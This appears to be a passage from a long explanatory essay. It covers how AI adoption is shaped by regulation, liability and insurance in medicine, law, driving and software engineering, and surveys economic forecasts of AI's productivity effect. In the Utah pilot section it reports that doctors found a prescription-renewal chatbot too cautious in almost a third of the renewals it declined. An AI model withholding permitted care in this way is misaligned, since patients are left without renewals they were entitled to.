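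Payment can affect a tool's adoption more than regulatory approval does. In 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with computer-aided detection, an early form of AI. By 2010 they were using it on about 74 per cent of mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms, taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002, had found that clinics with the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. Approval and payment together had spread the tool quickly, but most of the expected benefit did not follow. Medicare did not stop the extra payment until 2018.

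Some hospital managers now see the rules as the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz runs New York City's public hospitals, the largest such system in the country. He said in March 2026 that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. Katz would let AI read mammograms first and send only the abnormal ones to a doctor. Another chief executive on the panel said that when his hospitals' AI clears a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong about three times in 10,000. That is impressive if true, but it doesn't count false alarms, the reason the earlier software failed. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only readings would immediately kill patients. New York could not allow them on its own, because federal law requires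 a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram.

### Who pays when the AI is wrong

American malpractice law holds the doctor responsible whether or not AI was involved, and software companies seldom face liability, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Hospitals may share the cost. Jurors in an experiment were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing a cancer or a brain bleed if the AI had flagged it. They were less likely to do so when they knew how often the AI was wrong. A doctor who overrules the software therefore takes a legal risk, even where overruling it is good medicine. That gives cautious doctors a reason to follow AI once they have it, and perhaps a reason not to want it.

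Insurers also worry that one fault could cause many claims at once. Suppose that 1,000 clinics each have a 1 per cent chance per year of an error that costs $1 million. If the errors are independent, an insurer expects about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and will rarely see more than twenty. Now suppose that all the clinics use the same AI system, which has a 1 per cent chance per year of a fault that harms one patient at every clinic, again at $1 million each. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a single loss of $1 billion once a century on average. The insurer has to hold far more capital against the second risk and has no claims history to help price it.

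Many insurers decline to cover autonomous AI. Mousa reports that malpractice policies now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that the insurer Berkley sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital without cover can't risk letting software sign reports, however accurate it is. But insurance can also speed adoption. The maker of IDx-DR promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the software's mistakes if they have used it as the label prescribes. This puts the risk on the company that knows most about the error rate and gives the clinic one less reason to wait. Insurers could offer similar cover more widely if they had claims data, but they will get that data only if somebody uses autonomous AI first.

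### The Utah pilots

A 2024 Utah law set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can waive a state rule for one company and one product, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. A waiver lasts up to a year, with at most two extensions of a year each, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The first medical pilot went to Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The chatbot checks a patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy.

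Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months, as judged by Doctronic's own doctors. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewal in about 720. The first doctor agreed with about 655 of these recommendations, and at least one of two doctors agreed with about 700. The AI did not recommend renewal for the other 280, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in almost a third of them. An early state update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits.

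In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board's head, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that members had learned of it from the news. Smith pointed out that the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that patients' conditions often change within six months (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every decision and that the board's role was advisory.

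The state did tighten the terms. It removed two drugs, one of them for irregular heartbeats. It also raised the threshold for moving to the second phase, in which the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacist, from 250 renewals in total to 250 in each group of medicines. The change matters because a total spread over 190 drugs would provide almost no evidence about any one of them. Even 250 renewals without a serious error show only, by the rule of thumb for robotaxis, that the error rate is below about 1.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

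The second kind of pilot goes further by letting AI issue new prescriptions. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year trial in which AI prescribes for acne, using photographs and the patient's answers. It can choose only from approved creams and gels, and it must turn away minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, covering 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, daily at first and later through a weekly sample. The state's general rules for such pilots are stricter at the start, requiring two doctors to approve every prescription. They allow a company to advance only if doctors agree with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time and the AI has never missed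 a mandatory stopping point.

In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. Utah now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover that includes AI, and must issue each prescription under a licensed physician's name. It is unknown whether a court would make the AI company pay as well as that physician. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled this, mostly because nobody had asked them to.

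Federal law could still stop the pilots. Utah can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA says it has not authorised any AI chatbots, but has signalled that it will mostly leave them alone under the current administration. A different administration could reverse that approach without a new statute.

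### Law: cheaper drafting, more of it

Lawyers can draft with AI without anyone's permission. But American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice or represent clients, and most also bar non-lawyers from owning law firms. Software that advises a tenant directly therefore risks breaking the rules against unauthorised practice. In 2023 DoNotPay, a start-up, dropped a plan to have AI coach a defendant in traffic court after its founder reported threats from state bar associations. If a lawyer files a document that cites invented cases, the court punishes the lawyer. In an early case that year, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

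Removing these rules might not make justice cheap. The legal scholar Justin Curl, together with Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that opponents would still respond to each other's efforts, and that judges and lawyers would still have to read and decide.

A standard economic model of a contest shows how rivalry between opponents can use up the savings from cheaper drafting. Two sides dispute a sum *V*, each page of argument costs *c*, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages filed. A side that files *x* pages against its opponent's *y* can expect to gain

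*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *c* × *x*

If each side files the number of pages that is best for it given what the other files, each files *V*/(4*c*) pages, where *V* is the amount in dispute and *c* is the cost of a page. Each therefore spends *V*/4, whatever a page costs. In a dispute over $100,000 with pages at $100 each, each side files 250 pages and spends $25,000. If AI cuts the cost of a page to $10, each side files 2,500 pages and still spends $25,000. Their chances of winning are unchanged, but the judge has ten times as much to read.

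Real cases are less extreme, since courts limit the length of filings and a tenth brief persuades less than the first. The model also doesn't cover wills and other work without an opponent, where cheaper drafting should lower prices. Its largest omission is people who have no lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that poor Americans got no help or too little with 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. Even a mediocre AI adviser could change the result for a tenant who would otherwise file nothing, and the practice rules may do that tenant more harm than good. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021, and Utah has allowed experiments with legal services since 2020, but most states have not followed.

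### Roads: permission by state

Self-driving systems do not need federal approval before they go on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal road safety agency can order a recall. A car without required equipment such as a steering wheel needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. Everything else depends largely on the states.

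Waymo's technology was the same in California, Texas and New York, but the states regulate driverless cars differently. California requires one permit to run them and another to charge passengers. Texas stops its cities from banning them, and a law passed in 2025 added a requirement for state authorisation. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan the next month for lack of support in the legislature.

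Liability is simpler for a robotaxi than for a hospital's AI. With nobody at the wheel, an injured person will usually sue the company that runs the car. That company also collects the fares, so it can weigh the cost of accidents against its revenue and insure the whole fleet. In medicine the vendor gets the revenue while the doctor carries most of the risk, which may be one reason autonomy has gone further on some American streets than in radiology departments. Liability is less clear for privately owned cars with driver assistance. In 2025 a Florida jury put a third of the blame for a fatal crash on Tesla and awarded about $243 million against it, although the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 tries to settle the question in advance by making a designated company answerable for how a self-driving car behaves. The government plans to bring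 the full system into force in 2027.

Regulators can expand or withdraw a company's permission to operate based on its safety record. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and the company's robotaxi business never recovered.

### Air traffic control: a reform nobody opposes in principle

American air traffic control shows how long a public system can go without improvements that almost everyone wants. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* uses it as an example of institutions stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology despite obvious drawbacks. The case is a useful comparison because the missing technology isn't AI and has existed for decades.

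The FAA both runs the US air traffic control system and regulates it. Congress funds the system mostly year by year, but replacing radar and communications equipment takes much longer, and engineers have to do the work while aircraft are flying. A modernisation programme called NextGen began in the 2000s and fell far short of its promised benefits. In 2024 Congress's auditors judged 105 of the 138 systems in use to be unsustainable or potentially so. Canada moved its controllers into a separate non-profit company in 1996, paid for by charges on airlines. A US bill to make a similar change failed in 2017, partly because owners of small aircraft feared higher fees and less influence.

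Congress funded air traffic control reform after a crisis. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, and that spring controllers near Newark briefly lost radar and radio contact with aircraft. In July Congress approved $12.5 billion, and the government aimed to have a new system by the end of 2028. If it meets that target, a reform that had stalled for twenty years will have taken about four years once politicians were frightened enough to act. AI could help write the software or plan the changeover, but it couldn't have secured the funding vote in Congress.

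### Protection, waste and how long the barriers last

Rules against autonomous AI protect people, but less precisely than their defenders suggest. The mammography software passed its regulatory test and failed in clinics, so requiring evidence from real use would have spared many women an unnecessary biopsy. Requiring a doctor's signature is a weaker safeguard. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68 per cent. Many of those with prompts seem to have assumed that a film without one showed no cancer.

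The harm these rules do is harder to see because it falls on people who wait for a scan, run out of medicine or go to court alone. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, attributes resistance to medical AI mainly to health workers' economic fears. Doctors have an interest in keeping their monopoly, but Smith's point about blood thinners is correct whatever the motive. Narayanan and Kapoor don't defend every barrier. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they call it a credible concern that rules for high-risk AI could produce a "runaway bureaucracy".

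The EU has agreed to postpone the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which impose duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the courts, and from August 2027 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, after companies had lobbied for one and the technical standards had fallen behind schedule. In May 2026, the Parliament and member states agreed on new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Existing laws on medical devices and discrimination apply in the meantime.

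Perrone reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a Cicero Institute template. A company refused in one state can start in another, then return to the first with data. Utah took about two and a half years to go from passing its law to letting AI issue a new prescription, which is quick for medicine.

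The AI Futures Project thinks such barriers will matter little, because people use chatbots without asking their institutions and because superintelligent AI could persuade officials to cut red tape. The first reason holds for advice, but a doctor can't informally let a chatbot prescribe, and a hospital can't quietly let software sign its reports if it isn't insured. Informal use spreads AI as an assistant, but about as many people must still approve the work and answer for it.

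The evidence so far suggests that barriers are removed fastest where a few officials can waive them, the task is narrow and a mistake is easy to reverse, as with acne cream. They last longer where several bodies must agree or one error can kill, as in most hospital work and all air traffic control. This supports a prediction of slow diffusion for the rest of the 2020s, but less strongly for the 2030s, when states will have years of data from the pilots and insurers may have learned to price the risk. A death traced to an AI prescription could still close the Utah route as quickly as California stopped Cruise.

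## Software engineering, where few barriers stand in the way

Nobody needs a licence to write software for a living. A programmer can install a coding agent and use it on real work the same day, and outside a few fields such as aviation and medical devices, no regulator has to approve the result. If licences, liability and cautious institutions are what slow AI down, AI should change software engineering faster than any other profession, which makes software the hardest test of the normal-technology view.

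Developers can also check new code in seconds with automated tests, and they keep a record of every change, so a team can usually undo a bad one. Adapting tools is already part of a developer's job. The models are also more advanced in coding than in other professional work. Their scores on SWE-bench rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

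### How quickly developers took it up

By May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

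Anthropic sells the tool and employs some of its most expert users, so these figures are weak evidence about an ordinary firm. But developers elsewhere have also adopted AI quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which more than 70 per cent of developers reported using AI daily. Gallup found that 13 per cent of all American employees used AI daily in February 2026.

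Signs of AI use are rarer in the open-source packages that much other software depends on. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) reports that the share of changes with an explicit sign of AI, such as an agent named as co-author, rose from 0.48 per cent in August 2025 to 5.32 per cent in July 2026. The true share must be higher, since developers can use AI without disclosing it. Still, the gap between 5 and 80 per cent suggests that AI has spread unevenly even within the profession that adopted it fastest.

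### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor's June 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology is their fullest attempt to explain why software companies still employ engineers despite all this. The three layers of their sandwich are kinds of work: deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a checked product. A team may switch between them many times a day.

Writing code is only part of a software developer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time on it, depending on the study. Even if coding became instant, the rest of the work would take as long as before, so a developer at the top of that range would be only about 2.6 times as productive, and one at the bottom about 10 per cent more productive.

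They give different reasons why the outer layers, deciding and delivering, are hard to automate. Deciding requires knowledge of users, markets, regulations and the organisation's priorities. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision well, every competitor can use it just as easily, so people's judgement becomes valuable for harder decisions instead. Delivering still needs people because somebody has to be accountable, and today's models are too unreliable for a company to ship important code that nobody has tested or understood. Both layers require a deep understanding of the system, which takes engineers time to build even if they write none of the code.

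Much of the confusion, in their view, comes from "vibe coding", in which a user tells an agent what to build and never looks at the code. Professionals mostly practise "agentic engineering", where a person supervises the agent and checks its work. This supervision is tiring, and the developer Simon Willison has described being mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. In a set of logged sessions with coding agents, developers saved only 44 per cent of the code the agents produced, and vibe-coded changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human-written ones. The developers had volunteered to have their sessions logged, so they may not be typical.

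The essay also offers other explanations for layoffs that companies have blamed on AI. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, but an activist investor had already demanded savings. About 150 of those cuts were in a single augmented-reality division, whereas cuts caused by AI would be expected to affect programmers throughout the company. New York State asks employers that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a cause. By late May, only the coffee company Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of roughly 25,000 lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may have reasons not to report automation as a cause.

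They also bet that engineers will keep this work even when anyone can ask for a program in plain English. Older programming languages such as FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL were also supposed to let non-specialists write their own software, but each time the hard part turned out to be judgement, which an easier language didn't supply. The precedent is suggestive, but none of those languages could write the program for the user.

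### From faster coding to more software

The best-known early experiment found that AI slowed developers down. Willison recounts that in 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each task on their own projects, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed it had saved them time. On average, they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

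That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones, though neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR considers both estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The refusals show that developers had become attached to the tools, but the first trial is a reason not to treat that attachment as proof of a large productivity gain.

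In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers that spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Part of the difference comes from tasks nobody would have bothered with before. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

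He and colleagues had better data than self-reports. They counted the pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before merging, of 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

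It is less certain how much of this AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Using this stricter method, they estimated that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Developers gained only about 12 per cent when they first adopted the tools, but the gains grew with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although productive people may simply use AI more. The company set no limits on AI spending, which reached $856 per developer per month for Claude Code alone. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

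A pull request is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, from pull requests to published software. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used three kinds of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. They then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

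| Measure | What it counts | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Code written | 17.3 |
| Commits | Sets of changes saved together | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | Changes proposed for review | 2.5 |
| Projects | Separate projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | Versions published for use | 1.3 |

Gains shrink as measures move further from typing code. Narayanan and Kapoor quote an eightfold rise in code and a 30 per cent rise in releases from this study. However, the eightfold rise comes from agents that work alongside a developer, and releases rose by only 20 per cent with those agents, so the correct comparison supports their argument better.

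Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and at zero it can't do so at all. If code *C* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and have equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), a stage produces

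*Y* = 1 / ∛(½/*C*³ + ½/*H*³)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 per cent, and an infinite amount would raise it by only 26 per cent. This limit is stricter than a calculation based on saved time would give, because it assumes that developers cannot use the hours they save on coding for reviewing, though in practice they can, at least partly.

Total use of new apps in their first three months also did not increase across four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, even though the number of new apps grew quickly on some of them. A growing share of new apps found almost no audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them. They also couldn't observe the software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect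 most of the growth in these kinds of software, since consumers have limited time to spend on apps.

### Jobs and pay, by experience

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to track American jobs in occupations where programming is an important skill. Annual growth in these jobs has been about 3 percentage points lower since the launch of ChatGPT. The rate has nearly halved, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. Crane and Soto allowed for slower growth in the industries that employ coders, so a slump in the technology business doesn't explain the whole change.

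Within that total, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 is down nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022, while hiring of senior engineers has kept growing, according to *A proposal* (2026), a blog post about how to interview junior engineers. The same post reports that juniors' share of Anthropic's engineering hires has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent since 2025. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that senior and AI-related roles had led a 15 per cent rise in American software job listings.

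Pay has changed less than hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records up to June 2026 for all occupations that AI could affect heavily, including software. They found that employers had adjusted by hiring fewer young people and had left base salaries largely unchanged. Base salary excludes bonuses and company shares, which can make up much of a senior engineer's income, so the gap in total pay between juniors and seniors may have widened without showing up in these records.

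AI is probably not the only cause of the fall in entry-level employment in jobs exposed to AI. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work made beginners harder to train. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford, points out that AI models were still weak in 2022. With additional controls for such factors, the fall becomes notable only in 2024, when AI is a more plausible cause.

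A likely reason young developers are losing out is that agents now do the well-defined coding tasks employers used to hire beginners for. It seems less likely that they use AI badly. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised the output of engineers below senior level by 27 per cent and of senior engineers by 42 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Beginners also learned by doing the tasks that agents have taken over, and one reader commented under the June essay that within five years there won't be enough senior engineers to do the deciding and delivering.

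### An exception or a preview?

Narayanan and Kapoor treat software as roughly the fastest case of AI adoption. They argue that if AI has not caused mass layoffs in an industry with so few regulatory barriers, most other professions are likely to be even better protected. Other fields would also find it hard to copy software's automated tests and its ability to restore earlier versions. A lawyer has no automated test for whether a contract will hold up in court, and a hospital can't return a patient to an earlier condition if treatment goes wrong.

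Even within software, the gains varied with the age of the code. At He and colleagues' company, AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. But most offices run on old records systems and procedures that few people fully understand, and in that respect they are more like the older code.

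Other office work may still change in the same order as software, even if it changes later. Agents made code easy to produce, then review became the bottleneck and companies hired fewer beginners. Narayanan told machine-learning researchers in his July keynote that they had faced the question of how to adapt before the lawyers and journalists he had been advising. There is already some sign of the same sequence elsewhere, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap in young people's employment after excluding computer occupations and technology firms.

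The comparison is weakest on the number of jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast software, where demand grows as prices fall, with farming, where machines eliminated most jobs because people can eat only so much. Some office work is more like farming in this respect. A company files one set of annual accounts, however little it costs to prepare them. Licences and liability may delay automation in such professions, but they don't create more demand for the work once it is automated. AI could therefore affect accountants later than programmers and still eliminate more of their jobs.

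### What if agents decide and deliver too?

The sandwich argument fails if better agents can also take over the outer layers. One of these, delivering, has already begun to change. When human review became a bottleneck at He and colleagues' company, much of the work began to bypass it. Pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which human reviewers left a written comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

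The steady rate of reversals suggests that this did no obvious harm, but that rate counts only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Security flaws and code that nobody understands can take years to cause trouble, and an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code.

Open-source AI projects offer weaker evidence of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 per cent. But this group's work was already reviewed less often than others' in early 2024, before agents came into use, at a rate of about 50 per cent. For AI-assisted pull requests in general, the gap disappears after weighting by contributor.

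At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic calculates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, but human review has still become a bottleneck there. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged the results.

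To test models' judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unproductive direction and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. When the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. These were also choices about how to reach a goal that a person had set. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. In Epoch AI's November tests, models also struggled to pick out the findings that mattered.

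Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection in two ways. They argue that people move on to harder decisions as AI takes over the easier ones. This is difficult to refute, because any decision AI learns to make no longer counts as part of the human layer. They also argue that society can insist on human accountability even if the technical obstacles disappear. That is true, but a law could require a named person to answer for a product without requiring ten people to check it. Neither answer shows how many engineers the outer layers will need.

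Employment of experienced engineers would be a better test. Agents that could make decisions and deliver finished software would compete with senior engineers as well as beginners. Firms would then either stop hiring senior engineers or produce far more software with the ones they had. In late 2026, employers were still hiring more senior engineers. The data on software releases end in the spring, before the newest models came out.

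## Forecasts of modest economic growth from AI

Software developers who use AI write far more code but release only somewhat more software. Anyone forecasting economic growth has to account for similar gaps in every industry. Most forecasters estimate how much of the economy's work AI will make cheaper, and by how much. Their forecasts range from less than 0.1 to more than 1 percentage point of extra growth a year, although several of them use the same formula.

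### Adding up the savings

Suppose that handling customer enquiries accounts for 5 per cent of all costs in a country, and AI makes that work 20 per cent cheaper. The country can now produce everything it did before with 1 per cent less labour and capital, because 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If it puts the spare resources back to work, output rises by about 1 per cent. That is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), since the country gets more from the same inputs. With many tasks, the savings add up:

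TFP gain ≈ *s*₁ × *c*₁ + *s*₂ × *c*₂ + …

Here *s* is a task's share of GDP and *c* is the proportion by which its cost falls. Economists call this Hulten's theorem, after Charles Hulten, who proved a general version in 1978.

The formula is an approximation because firms also respond to a lower cost by doing more of the cheaper task. This adds almost nothing when the saving is small, since firms had presumably already chosen close to the cheapest mix of tasks, but it matters more when the saving is large. If AI cut the cost of handling customer enquiries by 90 per cent, the formula would give a gain of 4.5 per cent. The true gain would be 4.7 per cent if firms had to keep all tasks in the same proportions, and about 12 per cent if they kept spending the same share of their budgets on enquiries and handled many more of them.

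### Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) is the best-known application of the theorem. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from an estimate that tasks exposed to AI make up 19.9 per cent of American GDP. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of that work within ten years, or about 4.6 per cent of GDP. He puts the saving in labour costs at 27 per cent, the average from two experiments, one with customer-service agents (14 per cent) and one with office writing (40 per cent). Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by 14.4 per cent.

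0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The result is a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent after ten years, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu treats this as a ceiling because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. Finding the cause of a patient's persistent cough is harder, because the answer depends on context and nobody may ever confirm it. He lowers the estimate to 0.53 per cent to account for such tasks. This is about the reduction that would result if just over a quarter of the affected work were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on it as on the rest.

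The 23 per cent figure is probably the weakest input. It comes from research by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, where a firm may have to install cameras and train a system for each use. Using a general chatbot for correspondence costs a firm much less to set up.

Workers' reports also suggest that Acemoglu's estimate is too low. He allows for AI to affect 4.6 per cent of GDP over a decade, and the share of American work hours that AI assists is already higher than that. In May 2026, users thought AI was saving them time equal to 2.2 per cent of all work hours. If labour is just over half of costs, that would be a total saving of about 1.2 per cent, nearly twice his ten-year figure. But these are users' guesses, and most executives have noticed no effect on their firm's productivity.

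### The same formula with other inputs

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), an analysis for the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, reaches a larger estimate than Acemoglu's, mainly because it interprets the same data differently. It puts the exposed share of GDP at 40 per cent, twice Acemoglu's figure. Both start from a study that sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu leaves out the group in which AI could do between 50 and 90 per cent of a task, because he takes that group's score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half. Arnon includes those tasks and counts them at 70 per cent. Doubling the exposed share doubles the result, so this choice alone would raise Acemoglu's estimate to about 1.3 per cent.

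Arnon also expects savings on labour costs to grow from 25 to 40 per cent over the coming decades, and adds an adoption curve based on earlier technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing. AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of profitable new uses. By 2035, TFP is 1.5 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, and by 2075 it is 3.7 per cent higher. The adoption curve may be too slow. In Arnon's historical data, between 40 and 50 per cent of workers used a new technology ten years after its first mass-market product, and generative AI reached that level in under four years. However, using AI for something is much easier than using it for every task where it would be profitable, and the model's results depend on how quickly that fuller adoption happens.

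Three other estimates are higher still. The Forecasting Research Institute, reviewing earlier work, reports that Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD expect AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. They count tasks that GPT-4 could do with extra software built around it, which makes the share of tasks exposed to AI much larger. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add almost 1.5 points a year to growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Labour productivity rises by more than TFP because firms also buy more equipment when it becomes more useful. With a labour share of 55 per cent, Goldman's figure is equivalent to about 0.8 points of TFP growth.

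Among official bodies, the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for American lawmakers, is near the bottom of the range. In its February 2026 outlook, it raised its forecast of annual total factor productivity growth over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points because of AI, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*.

| Forecast | Measure and horizon | Effect of AI | Main assumptions |
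|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP after ten years | 0.66%, or 0.07 points a year | 20% of GDP exposed, 23% of that profitable to automate, total cost saving of 14.4% |
| Congressional Budget Office | US TFP growth, 2026 to 2036 | 0.1 points a year | More investment in AI and more use of it |
| Penn Wharton | US TFP by 2035 | 1.5%, or about 0.15 points a year | 40% exposed, 23% of that profitable at first, labour saving of 25% rising to 40%, gradual adoption |
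| OECD | TFP growth over ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | Exposure varies by sector, and slow sectors hold back the total |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth over ten years | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year | Many more tasks exposed, with a range for adoption and profitability |
| Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity growth, over ten years once adoption is widespread | About 1.5 points a year | Broad automation of office tasks, with displaced workers finding other jobs |

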